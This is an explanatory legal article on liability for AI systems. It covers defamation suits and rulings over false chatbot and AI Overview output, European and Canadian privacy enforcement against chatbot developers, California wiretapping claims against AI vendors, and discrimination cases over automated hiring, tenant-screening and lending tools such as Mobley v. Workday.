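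The case has moved slowly since the company filed it in March 2025, partly because Google tried to take it to federal court. In January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports. As of early December, no court appears to have decided whether the statements were defamatory or whether Google was at fault.

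A Canadian case may avoid the question of fault. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over an AI summary that identified him as a sex offender. In Canada, a claimant has to show only that the defendant published damaging words about them. The defendant must then establish a defence, such as truth. Google could still dispute that it was the publisher, so attribution may matter more than negligence in this case.

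### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

German law also allowed two related publishing companies in Munich to obtain an order against Google without proving fault. Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for their online shop, and that search produced an AI Overview above the ordinary results. The overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, subscription traps and frequent name changes. The system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. One page it cited, a law firm's article, warned about those companies and did not mention the publishers.

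The publishers complained to Google by email on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. Three weeks later it asked for more information. On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) granted most of the interim injunction the publishers had requested, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The ruling became widely known in June.

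Google relied on the protection that German law gives search engines. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine cannot be expected to check every page it links to, and has to act only once someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that this rule does not cover AI Overviews, because the overviews are Google's own statements. Google's AI had evaluated the search results, then reworded and reorganized them. Above all, the overview contained claims that none of the linked pages made.

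The judges thought Google could check such claims by comparing an AI overview with its sources. They also thought that making Google liable would not threaten the search engine, since people can use the internet without AI summaries. Finally, they worried that victims might otherwise have nobody to sue, because the publishers could not act against the linked websites, which had never made the false claims.

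Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a false statement does not become lawful because readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, since many people read only the front page. The overview was a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to look further. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if everybody had to check all its sources.

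The judges gave Google's freedom of expression limited weight because they regarded the service mainly as a business activity and because the criticism, which an algorithm had generated, did not express any person's conviction.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The theory is limited in two ways. The publishers sought an injunction, whereas damages under the same part of German law would require fault. The judges also did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains about it, because these publishers had already complained.

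This casts some doubt on Schneier's prediction that the ruling could be "devastating" for AI Overviews. He multiplies Google's five trillion searches a year by a 10% error rate to estimate 16,000 false summaries every second. The estimate assumes every search produces an overview, and he accepts that most of the errors are harmless. A duty to correct reported falsehoods would cost Google far less than a duty to prevent all of them.

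Google announced on 12 June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). It told The Decoder that its overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. There appears to have been no decision by early December. German law does not allow interim cases to go beyond the regional appeal court, so the Federal Court of Justice could rule on the point only in a separate, full lawsuit.

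### The Hamburg order against xAI

The Hamburg Regional Court had reached a similar result in September 2025. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users from an account on X. It posted there that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayer money. Campact denied this and obtained an interim order against xAI. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because it had appeared on the company's account.

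Attribution was easier in Hamburg than in Munich because a post on Grok's account looks like a post from any other organisation, and xAI could not use the special protection for search engines. Publication was also obvious, because anybody could read the answer. But the Hamburg judges made their order quickly and without a hearing, so the longer Munich judgment is a better guide to how other German courts may reason.

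### Does Section 230 protect AI output?

In the United States, Google could build a much stronger defence from its Munich argument. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta. Courts have generally applied this protection even after the victim has complained to the service. If it covered Gemini's answers, Starbuck's letters to Google would not remove the protection.

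Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The case against protecting AI output is that the developer's model writes the answer to a user's question, so the developer is at least partly responsible for it. Schneier compares an AI summary to a newspaper article, because it rewrites other people's words instead of passing them on. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have also said that it should not cover generative AI, though judges may give little weight to what legislators say decades later.

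The opposing argument is that a model only recombines other people's writing in response to a user's instructions. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued over a Google search result that placed his name next to the words "indecency with a child". The words came from an unrelated case listed beside his on the same page. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, because automatically shortening somebody else's text did not make Google its author. A developer could argue that an AI summary is a more advanced version of the same process.

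That comparison works for only some AI output. Courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, a test that a federal appeals court applied in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). If an AI summary accurately repeats a false accusation from a news site, the developer has a plausible defence because the accusation came from the site. If a user writes a lie and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar, the lie came from the user. But if the system invents a lawsuit, as Wolf River alleges, the false part came from the system itself.

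No American appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a language model composes. OpenAI defeated Walters on other grounds, and Google did not use the defence in its motion against Starbuck. At the Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a case about recommended videos, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect content written by AI. The Court resolved the case without ruling on Section 230.

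In 2024, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held in *Anderson v. TikTok* that a platform's recommendations of other people's videos can be the platform's own expression, which Section 230 does not protect. Under that reasoning, Section 230 would be even less likely to protect a paragraph generated by Google's own model. Delaware's state judges don't have to follow the decision, but Starbuck could cite it if Google later raises Section 230 as a defence.

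## How have privacy laws been applied to chatbots?

A person falsely accused by a chatbot usually can't win a defamation claim without showing that someone else received the answer, but privacy law has no such requirement. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about them, including false information, and a regulator can act even if only the complainant saw it. American claimants have mostly relied on wiretapping laws, which protect a conversation from outsiders whether or not anything in it is false.

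### Lawful basis, transparency and accuracy

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a general chatbot, the controller is normally the developer.

A controller needs one of six legal grounds, called lawful bases, to use personal data. Consent is the best known, but a developer that trains a model on billions of web pages cannot ask everyone mentioned in them. Developers therefore usually claim a "legitimate interest". They must need the data for a genuine purpose, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to clarify that AI training can qualify as a legitimate interest, according to PPC Land.

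The duty of transparency requires the controller to explain what data it uses, why it uses it, and what rights people have. This duty also covers people who have never used the chatbot but whose data the developer collected from the web. The duty of accuracy requires the controller to keep personal data correct and take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for the purpose it is used for.

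### Italy's fine on OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI suspended the service there, and the Garante lifted the ban conditionally in April. OpenAI then published a notice about its use of personal data for training, let people object to that use, and began asking users their age.

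In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) imposes €9 million of this for failing to meet requirements on lawful basis, transparency and age checks when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Another €5.68 million is for not properly carrying out a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered. The remaining €320,000 is for not reporting the bug to the Garante, though OpenAI had reported it to an authority that had no jurisdiction.

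The Garante found in its decision that OpenAI could not show it had chosen any lawful basis before it started using data to train ChatGPT. That finding is narrower than the Garante's statement, quoted in ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". Even if the fine had been upheld, it would not have established that training on public web pages is unlawful.

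On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose service affects several countries answers mainly to one lead authority, in the country of its main European establishment. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. The Garante brought formal charges in January 2024, but on 15 February Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment and became the lead authority. The Garante issued its fine nearly nine months later.

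The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before February 2024. Judge Damiana Colla disagreed. She relied on a 2019 opinion in which the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded that a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. She also thought the Garante's approach would force courts to examine the kind of breach before they could tell which authority was allowed to investigate it. She did not need to decide OpenAI's nine other objections, several of which challenged the findings against it.

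*Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment, argues that it may have left nobody able to punish OpenAI's conduct at launch. Ireland's power comes from OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which Ireland recognised only after that conduct took place. On this reasoning, the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating, could defeat all of those cases by opening a European office shortly before the first fine. The 2019 opinion partly answers this critique. It says that a transferred case continues before the lead authority, which implies that the lead authority can decide it. But the opinion is guidance rather than law, and a court could settle the point only after Ireland brought such a case.

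By March 2026, no other European authority had issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Regulators had achieved more through pressure than through final decisions. After talks with the Irish authority, Meta delayed its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts by nearly a year, then went ahead with better notices and an easier way to object. The Irish authority also took X to court in August 2024 over its use of posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Neither outcome gave other developers a ruling to follow.

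### The Replika fine

In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million. Replika lets people create a "virtual companion" that can act as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante had blocked it in February 2023. Until then, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, Luka had identified no lawful basis for using personal data, had published an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks, although it said children could not use the service. The age checks it added later were still deficient, and the Garante ordered Luka to comply.

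The reasoning in the Rome judgment would help Luka only if the company had gained a recognised main establishment elsewhere in Europe before the decision, and the summary describes the matter as a national case. Whether Luka had a lawful basis at each stage of building and running the AI model is a harder question, which the Garante left for a separate investigation. Both Italian fines were therefore for fairly basic failures of preparation, not for what a chatbot had told anyone.

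### What "accurate" means for generated text

The Garante had also accused OpenAI of breaching the duty of accuracy, because ChatGPT gave false answers about people. It treated the alleged breach as ongoing in February 2024, so it referred the question to the Irish authority without deciding it. The Irish authority does not appear to have published an answer.

OpenAI argued in its defence that nobody can make a language model completely accurate and that it had never presented ChatGPT as a reliable source of facts. This argument has some force because, under the wording of the GDPR, accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An invented biography, for example, may be acceptable in a short story though not in a medical file. If ChatGPT's purpose is only to produce plausible text, a false sentence about a real person might not count as inaccurate.

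A task force of European data protection authorities accepted part of this in May 2024. It recognised that OpenAI trains its models to generate language and not necessarily to give correct information, but thought users were likely to believe ChatGPT's output about people. It considered OpenAI's warnings helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. The task force called its views preliminary.

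The argument from purpose has probably weakened since then. A developer that adds web search to its chatbot and promotes it as a way to find things out can't easily argue that the chatbot's purpose doesn't require factual accuracy. The developer can still rely on the word "reasonable", since the GDPR doesn't require every answer to be right.

Canadian regulators have given the most detailed account of what reasonable steps might involve. Canada's privacy laws require personal information to be as accurate as its intended use demands, which resembles the European rule. In May 2026, the federal, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners found that OpenAI had breached this duty with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI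 had tested its models' accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history, but never on people in general. OpenAI's warnings were not prominent enough, did not consistently tell users to check facts, and gave no information about errors concerning individuals. Users often had no sources to check an answer against.

On this view, a developer has to measure how often its model is wrong about people, tell users, and give them a practical way to verify an answer. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings, but it had already retired both models, added web search with links to sources, and begun publishing tests of its newer models' accuracy. The federal commissioner treated the complaint as conditionally resolved. The British Columbia and Alberta commissioners did not, because they concluded that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent their provinces' laws require for data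 taken from the web. In Europe, the GDPR lets developers rely on the legitimate interest ground instead of consent.

Correcting a false answer is harder than correcting a database, because a model has no editable entry for each person. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it could not make a trained model forget particular information. Instead, it can direct the model to search the web for current facts or add the person to a "blocklist" that keeps their details out of answers. It does this only if it can verify that the information concerns the person who complained. People with common names may therefore have no remedy, even though a model is more likely to confuse them with somebody else.

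### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Holmen has never faced a criminal charge. The story correctly gave his home town and number of sons, which would have made it more believable to anyone who knew him. When he complained, OpenAI sent a standard reply.

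The privacy group noyb (2025) filed a complaint on Holmen's behalf with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. The group argued that OpenAI had breached the duty of accuracy. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and it suggested a fine. It acknowledged that ChatGPT had since gained web search and was less likely to repeat the story, but the original conversation remained.

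OpenAI could hardly argue that the murder story was accurate for any purpose a user might have in asking who Holmen was. Its best defence is probably that it took reasonable steps. If the authority disagrees, it will have to decide what else OpenAI should have done before Holmen complained, and whether blocking his name after the complaint would be enough.

There has been no decision, and noyb still listed the complaint as pending in about November 2026, 20 months after filing it. The group had tried to keep the complaint in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Irish office consisted mainly of sales staff and had no real control over the model, but the Irish authority had taken the lead by June 2025. An earlier complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy, which noyb filed in Austria in April 2024, also went to Ireland. It reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078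 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

Some complaints end without a ruling. The Data Protection Commission (2026) describes a dispute between OpenAI and a user who wanted their personal data. OpenAI supplied it, said that the user's email address did not appear in its training data, and promised to filter the user's verified details out of future training. The Commission asked whether the user was satisfied, received no reply, and treated the complaint as settled in May 2025. In February 2026, however, the Commission opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok.

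### Why a chatbot's vendor may count as an eavesdropper

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Many American claimants have turned to the California Invasion of Privacy Act, passed in 1967 to stop telephone tapping. Section 631 forbids reading or trying to learn the contents of a message in transit unless everyone in the conversation consents. It also covers a business that helps someone else do this. Section 632 forbids eavesdropping on or recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent.

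Anyone whose rights a company violates can claim $5,000 per violation or three times their actual loss, whichever is greater, and doesn't have to prove any loss. A company that handles 100,000 customer calls could in theory owe $500 million if each call were a violation. Federal wiretapping law is much less useful to claimants because it generally requires only one party's consent, and the business that installed the chatbot has usually given it.

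A person cannot eavesdrop on their own conversation, so a shop may read the messages that customers send it. But many shops rent their chatbots from another company, whose servers receive every word. Whether that company is eavesdropping depends on whether a court treats it as the shop's tool, like a tape recorder, or as an outsider the shop has allowed to listen. California's Supreme Court considered a similar question about a human listener in *Ribas v. Clark* (1985). It held that a man could sue a lawyer who had listened on an extension to his call with his wife, even though she had asked the lawyer to listen.

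### "Capability" or "actual use"

Federal judges in California disagree about when a software vendor counts as a third party to a conversation. *Graham v. Noom* (2021) concerned software that recorded visits to a website. The judge treated the vendor as an extension of the website's owner because nobody alleged that it had used the recordings for itself. Under this "actual use" test, a vendor that only stores and processes conversations for its client does not count as a third party.

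In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked only whether the vendor was capable of using the conversations for its own purposes. He reasoned that section 631 bans reading a message and separately bans using what one has learned from it, so the first ban would be redundant if a claimant had to prove use to show unlawful reading.

*Ambriz v. Google* shows how much this choice matters. The claimants had called the customer service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu. Google's AI software answered some of the calls, and when a human employee took over, it kept listening, transcribed the conversation and suggested replies. Google's terms said it would not train its models on this data without the client's permission. In February 2025, Judge Rita Lin applied the capability test and refused to dismiss the claim. She thought the terms suggested that Google was technically able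 to use the calls, even if it had promised not to. Under the actual use test, the same promise would have been a strong defence.

In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a woman phoned a Domino's restaurant to order a pizza and gave her name, address and card details to an AI assistant owned by ConverseNow, a separate company. She alleged that ConverseNow used such calls to improve its own products. In August 2025, Judge Susan Illston let her claims under both sections proceed. This case is easier for the claimant than *Ambriz*, because a vendor that uses customers' calls to improve its own products could lose under either test. Both rulings decided only motions to dismiss.

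The capability test follows the wording of section 631 more closely, and claimants do not have to prove at the outset what happened inside a vendor's servers. But almost any company that processes conversations on its own computers could use those conversations for something else, so nearly every vendor counts as an outsider under the test. Vendors also have little reason to promise not to use conversations for other purposes, since the promise will not protect them. A business is safest if it tells callers at the beginning that another company's AI will process the conversation and lets them refuse.

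Claimants still have to prove that the vendor read messages in transit. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a customer sued the shoe company Converse over its website chat service, which ran on Salesforce's software. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse because she had no evidence that Salesforce had read her messages while they were being sent. The decision does not bind other courts. Judge Jay Bybee would also have held that the ban on tapping telephone wires does not apply to internet messages.

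Another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, called the Act's language "a total mess" in October 2025 and urged California's legislature to rewrite it. The state Senate had voted that June to exempt ordinary commercial uses of data, but the bill stalled in the Assembly that year.

### Agents that read other people's messages

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to arrange dinner with a friend. The agent searches the user's inbox and finds an email in which the friend describes her depression. The friend hasn't agreed to let the agent read this, even if the user has agreed to let it read everything.

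The GDPR does not apply to people who handle data for purely personal purposes, so the user probably has no duties to the friend under it. This exemption does not cover a company that provides the agent. If that company is a controller, it needs its own lawful basis for handling the friend's data, and a stronger justification for handling information about her health. The user's consent cannot supply either. Keeping the email only long enough to arrange the dinner would be far easier to defend than storing it or training a model on it. When a business uses an agent on its employees' inboxes, the business will usually be the controller, and the GDPR's limits on automated decisions may also apply.

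The duty of accuracy may be stricter for agents than for chatbots. A developer can argue that a chatbot's purpose is only to generate text, but an agent that reads an email and acts on it needs to get the facts right. If the agent misreads a friend's message and tells the friend's employer that she has resigned, the agent's purpose counts against the developer.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, published its early views on agents in January 2026, though not as formal guidance. It considers organisations responsible for data protection in the agents they develop or deploy. It warned that companies may define an agent's purpose too broadly so that it can do almost anything, or give it more personal information than a task requires. Spain's data protection authority published more detailed advice in February that also covers what agents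 should be allowed to remember. Under either approach, a company would struggle to justify giving the dinner agent ten years of email when it needed only the friend's recent messages and a calendar.

In California, when an agent reads an email may matter more than why. An agent that opens an email already in the user's inbox is probably not intercepting it in transit, and federal law on stored messages lets the recipient authorise access. An agent that scans messages as they arrive faces greater legal risk. In 2013, a federal judge refused to dismiss wiretapping claims over Google's scanning of Gmail messages to target advertising. The claims included people who did not use Gmail but had written to someone who did. Google settled a later suit brought on behalf of such people.

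Recording live conversations is riskier still. In August 2025, a man sued Otter, which sells an AI notetaker, because the notetaker had joined an online meeting and recorded him even though he did not use Otter. He alleged that the company used such recordings to train its models. Under California law, a meeting host's consent to the notetaker does not count as consent from everyone else on the call.

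## Who is liable when an AI system discriminates?

Anti-discrimination law may help a job applicant if software rejected them because of their race, sex, age or disability, or if it rejects people like them much more often than others. Defamation and privacy law may not help, because software can reject an applicant without making a false statement about them or reading anyone's messages. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes protect disabled people and workers aged 40 or over, and separate ones cover housing and credit.

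### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. An employer that sets its software to reject women commits disparate treatment, even though a machine carries out the instruction.

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent. The claimant challenges a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group much more than another. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and certain test scores, which excluded far more Black than white workers and had no proven connection to job performance. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

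Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs through a screening tool, which advances 100 of the men (50%) and 70 of the women (35%). The women's rate is 70% of the men's. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below four-fifths (80%) of the most successful group's rate is generally evidence of disparate impact. The tool would have had to advance 80 women to reach that threshold.

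The guideline is a rule of thumb, and it doesn't cover age or disability. Courts also consider whether a gap could be due to chance. In this example, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 400 times. If five of ten men and three of ten women succeeded, the gap would prove very little, even though the ratio is only 60%. With large numbers, a tool can pass the guideline even when chance could not plausibly explain the gap. If a tool advanced 50% of 100,000 men and 45% of 100,000 women, the ratio would be 90%, but 5,000 more women would have advanced at the men's rate.

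Under Title VII, an employer can defend a disparity between groups by showing that the practice that caused it is related to the job and necessary for the business. For example, if a tool marks down people with gaps in their employment and so rejects more women who have cared for children, the employer would need evidence that those gaps help predict how well people do the job. Even then, the claimant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Age claims are easier to defend against, because the employer needs only to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

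### Derek Mobley's hundred rejections

The leading American case on AI and hiring concerns Workday, a California company whose software many large employers use to receive and screen applications. The plaintiff, Derek Mobley, is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. One job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing much the same work as a contractor. Another was at the insurer Unum, where he applied at 12:55 one morning and was rejected at 1:50.

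His CV listed a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could have inferred his race and approximate age. Some employers also required a Workday-branded personality test, and he says people with depression tend to do worse on it.

Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. Law and the Workplace (2024), a legal blog, reports that she found one man's experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, and that she could not tell whose use of the tools he was challenging. She found his second complaint stronger, reasoning that 100 rejections from employers in different industries, with Workday as the common factor, made it plausible that the software was the cause.

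Repeated rejections are weak evidence of discrimination. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026) that the applicants' lawyers cite a Workday witness as saying its system handled 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance, roughly one in 2,700 people who applied for 100 jobs would get no offers, and with so many applicants, this would happen to many people. Proving disparate impact requires success rates for whole groups.

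### How a software vendor became an "agent"

Federal employment discrimination law mainly regulates employers, and Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. But the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Appeals courts elsewhere had already applied this rule to outside companies, including one that administered a pension plan using tables that disadvantaged women.

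Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know the tool does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor could not be liable as an agent either, nobody would be liable for it.

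She also explained which vendors fall outside the rule. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and deletes everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not its agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is true of an email service that delivers the rejections. Workday's tools allegedly did play a part in those decisions, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

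The legal agent in this ruling is Workday, not its software, although Lin's wording sometimes blurs this, as when she compares delegating work to "an automated agent" with delegating it to a live human one. The ruling therefore does not address whether agency law should apply to AI systems themselves. It also does not excuse employers, who remain responsible for hiring they delegate.

Mobley's other main theory was that Workday was an "employment agency". Lin rejected it because the statutes define an agency as a business that finds workers for employers or jobs for workers. Mobley had found the vacancies himself, and Workday only screened him afterwards. Lin also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because, even if Workday knew that its tools had unequal effects, that would not show it intended them. He may bring those claims back if evidence of intent emerges, but for now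 the federal case depends entirely on disparate impact.

### The age collective

Four other applicants over 40 supported Mobley's request to turn the age claim into a collective action, which people have to join individually. Lin granted the request on 16 May 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The collective covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020, if its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and did not recommend them. The result must also have reached the employer or led to an automatic rejection. The collective excludes applicants whom the software screened only on criteria the employer had chosen, as in the spreadsheet example.

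One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday argued that it recommended nobody, since employers could ignore the results. Lin thought a "low" score could count as a refusal to recommend. She also held that members did not have to show they were qualified or would have got the job, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Individual qualifications could still affect who receives damages.

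Workday warned that notices might reach hundreds of millions of people, because its software had processed 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period. Lin replied that the size of an alleged wrong was no reason not to notify its possible victims. More than 15,000 people eventually joined. Preliminary certification has a low standard, and its only direct effect is that potential members receive notice of the case.

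### The case in late 2026

Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument on 6 March 2026. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, employment lawyer Bussing considers the decision unsurprising after years of such claims. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* case page, so the Ninth Circuit may not consider it until the case is over.

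The claimants had by then added sex discrimination and California law claims. On 22 June, Lin let the California claims proceed even for applicants who lived and sought work outside the state, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that Workday can be liable under state law even if an employer is not. Lin also allowed a claim that the tools infer illness from signs such as medical leave.

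Getting evidence may be a bigger obstacle for claimants than the law. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes two rulings against the claimants. In May, the court ruled that Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match were privileged because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, and in July it confirmed that Workday's contracts barred the company from freely accessing its customers' accounts. The claimants might have to seek the data from hundreds of employers that are not defendants.

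In September the claimants asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that nothing shows its AI scored most of the 15,000 people, and that the claimants' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. Workday also says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

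The last comparison is weak evidence because most applications fail everywhere, so applicants would tell similar stories of rejection whether or not the tools are biased. A useful comparison would be between the success rates of older and younger applicants at the 112 employers and the same rates at the other employers. The claimants have the burden of producing that comparison, and the missing age data is a serious weakness.

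Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members will have to pursue their claims individually, which few could afford. No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday says they assess only job qualifications. The ruling on agency came on a motion to dismiss and does not bind other judges, but it gives vendors a good reason to test their products for discrimination.

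### Three settlements

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, reached its first settlement over automated hiring in 2023. It had sued iTutorGroup, which hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The company had allegedly programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant noticed the problem when she submitted two applications that differed only in birth date and got an interview only for the one with the more recent date.

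The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants, an average of less than $1,825 each. It also had to invite them to reapply, adopt new policies and training, and stop asking for birth dates before making an offer. It had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so several of these terms mattered only if it resumed hiring there. The alleged rule was a simple age limit that a person had chosen, although the case is often described as an AI case. It shows that ordinary disparate treatment law applies to software, but it offers little guidance on models that learn their own criteria.

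SafeRent's product was closer to the one Workday sells. It gave landlords a score for each prospective tenant and a recommendation to accept or decline. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher and a good reference from her previous landlord, scored 324 and was turned down for the flat. She and others alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by relying heavily on credit history and ignoring vouchers, through which the government pays most of a tenant's rent. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge refused to dismiss the main housing discrimination claims.

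In November 2024 a judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million, nearly half of it for legal fees, in which SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or recommendation for applicants who use vouchers unless an independent organisation has validated the scoring for fairness. Landlords can still see a voucher holder's credit record, but they must judge it themselves. The settlement changed a product that landlords used across the country, which a lawsuit against one landlord could not have done.

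In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that one of its models used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants for how former students there had repaid their loans. She also alleged that Earnest automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, failed to test its models for unequal effects, and gave some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusing them.

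Earnest denied the allegations. Under the settlement, it must stop these practices, keep an inventory of its models, test them regularly for discrimination and report to the attorney general. It therefore has to look for disparate impact before anyone complains, whereas in most disputes claimants have to find it from outside the company.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The complaint about inaccurate reasons rests on a separate duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. An American lender that refuses a credit application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. This duty applies whether a person or a model made the decision, even if the applicant doesn't suspect discrimination.

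Traditional scoring systems add up points, so the reasons for a refusal are fairly easy to find. The lender can compare the applicant's points with those of people who only just passed. If the applicant scored 30 fewer for existing debts and five fewer for income, debt was the main reason. Inputs to a machine-learning model can interact. For example, a short employment history might count against people with large debts but hardly affect anyone else. Two reasonable methods of explaining the same refusal may then give different reasons.

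The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, said in 2022 that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from explaining why it refused credit. In 2023 it added that a lender cannot pick the closest reason from a standard form if the form does not list the real one. For example, a borrower whom Earnest's model had marked down because of their college would learn nothing useful from "insufficient credit history". An accurate reason would let them correct a mistake or recognise possible discrimination, though it could not show how often the same factor led the lender to refuse other people.

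### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria

European law addresses the problem through privacy rules. Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Safeguards must apply, usually including a way to challenge the decision before a human.

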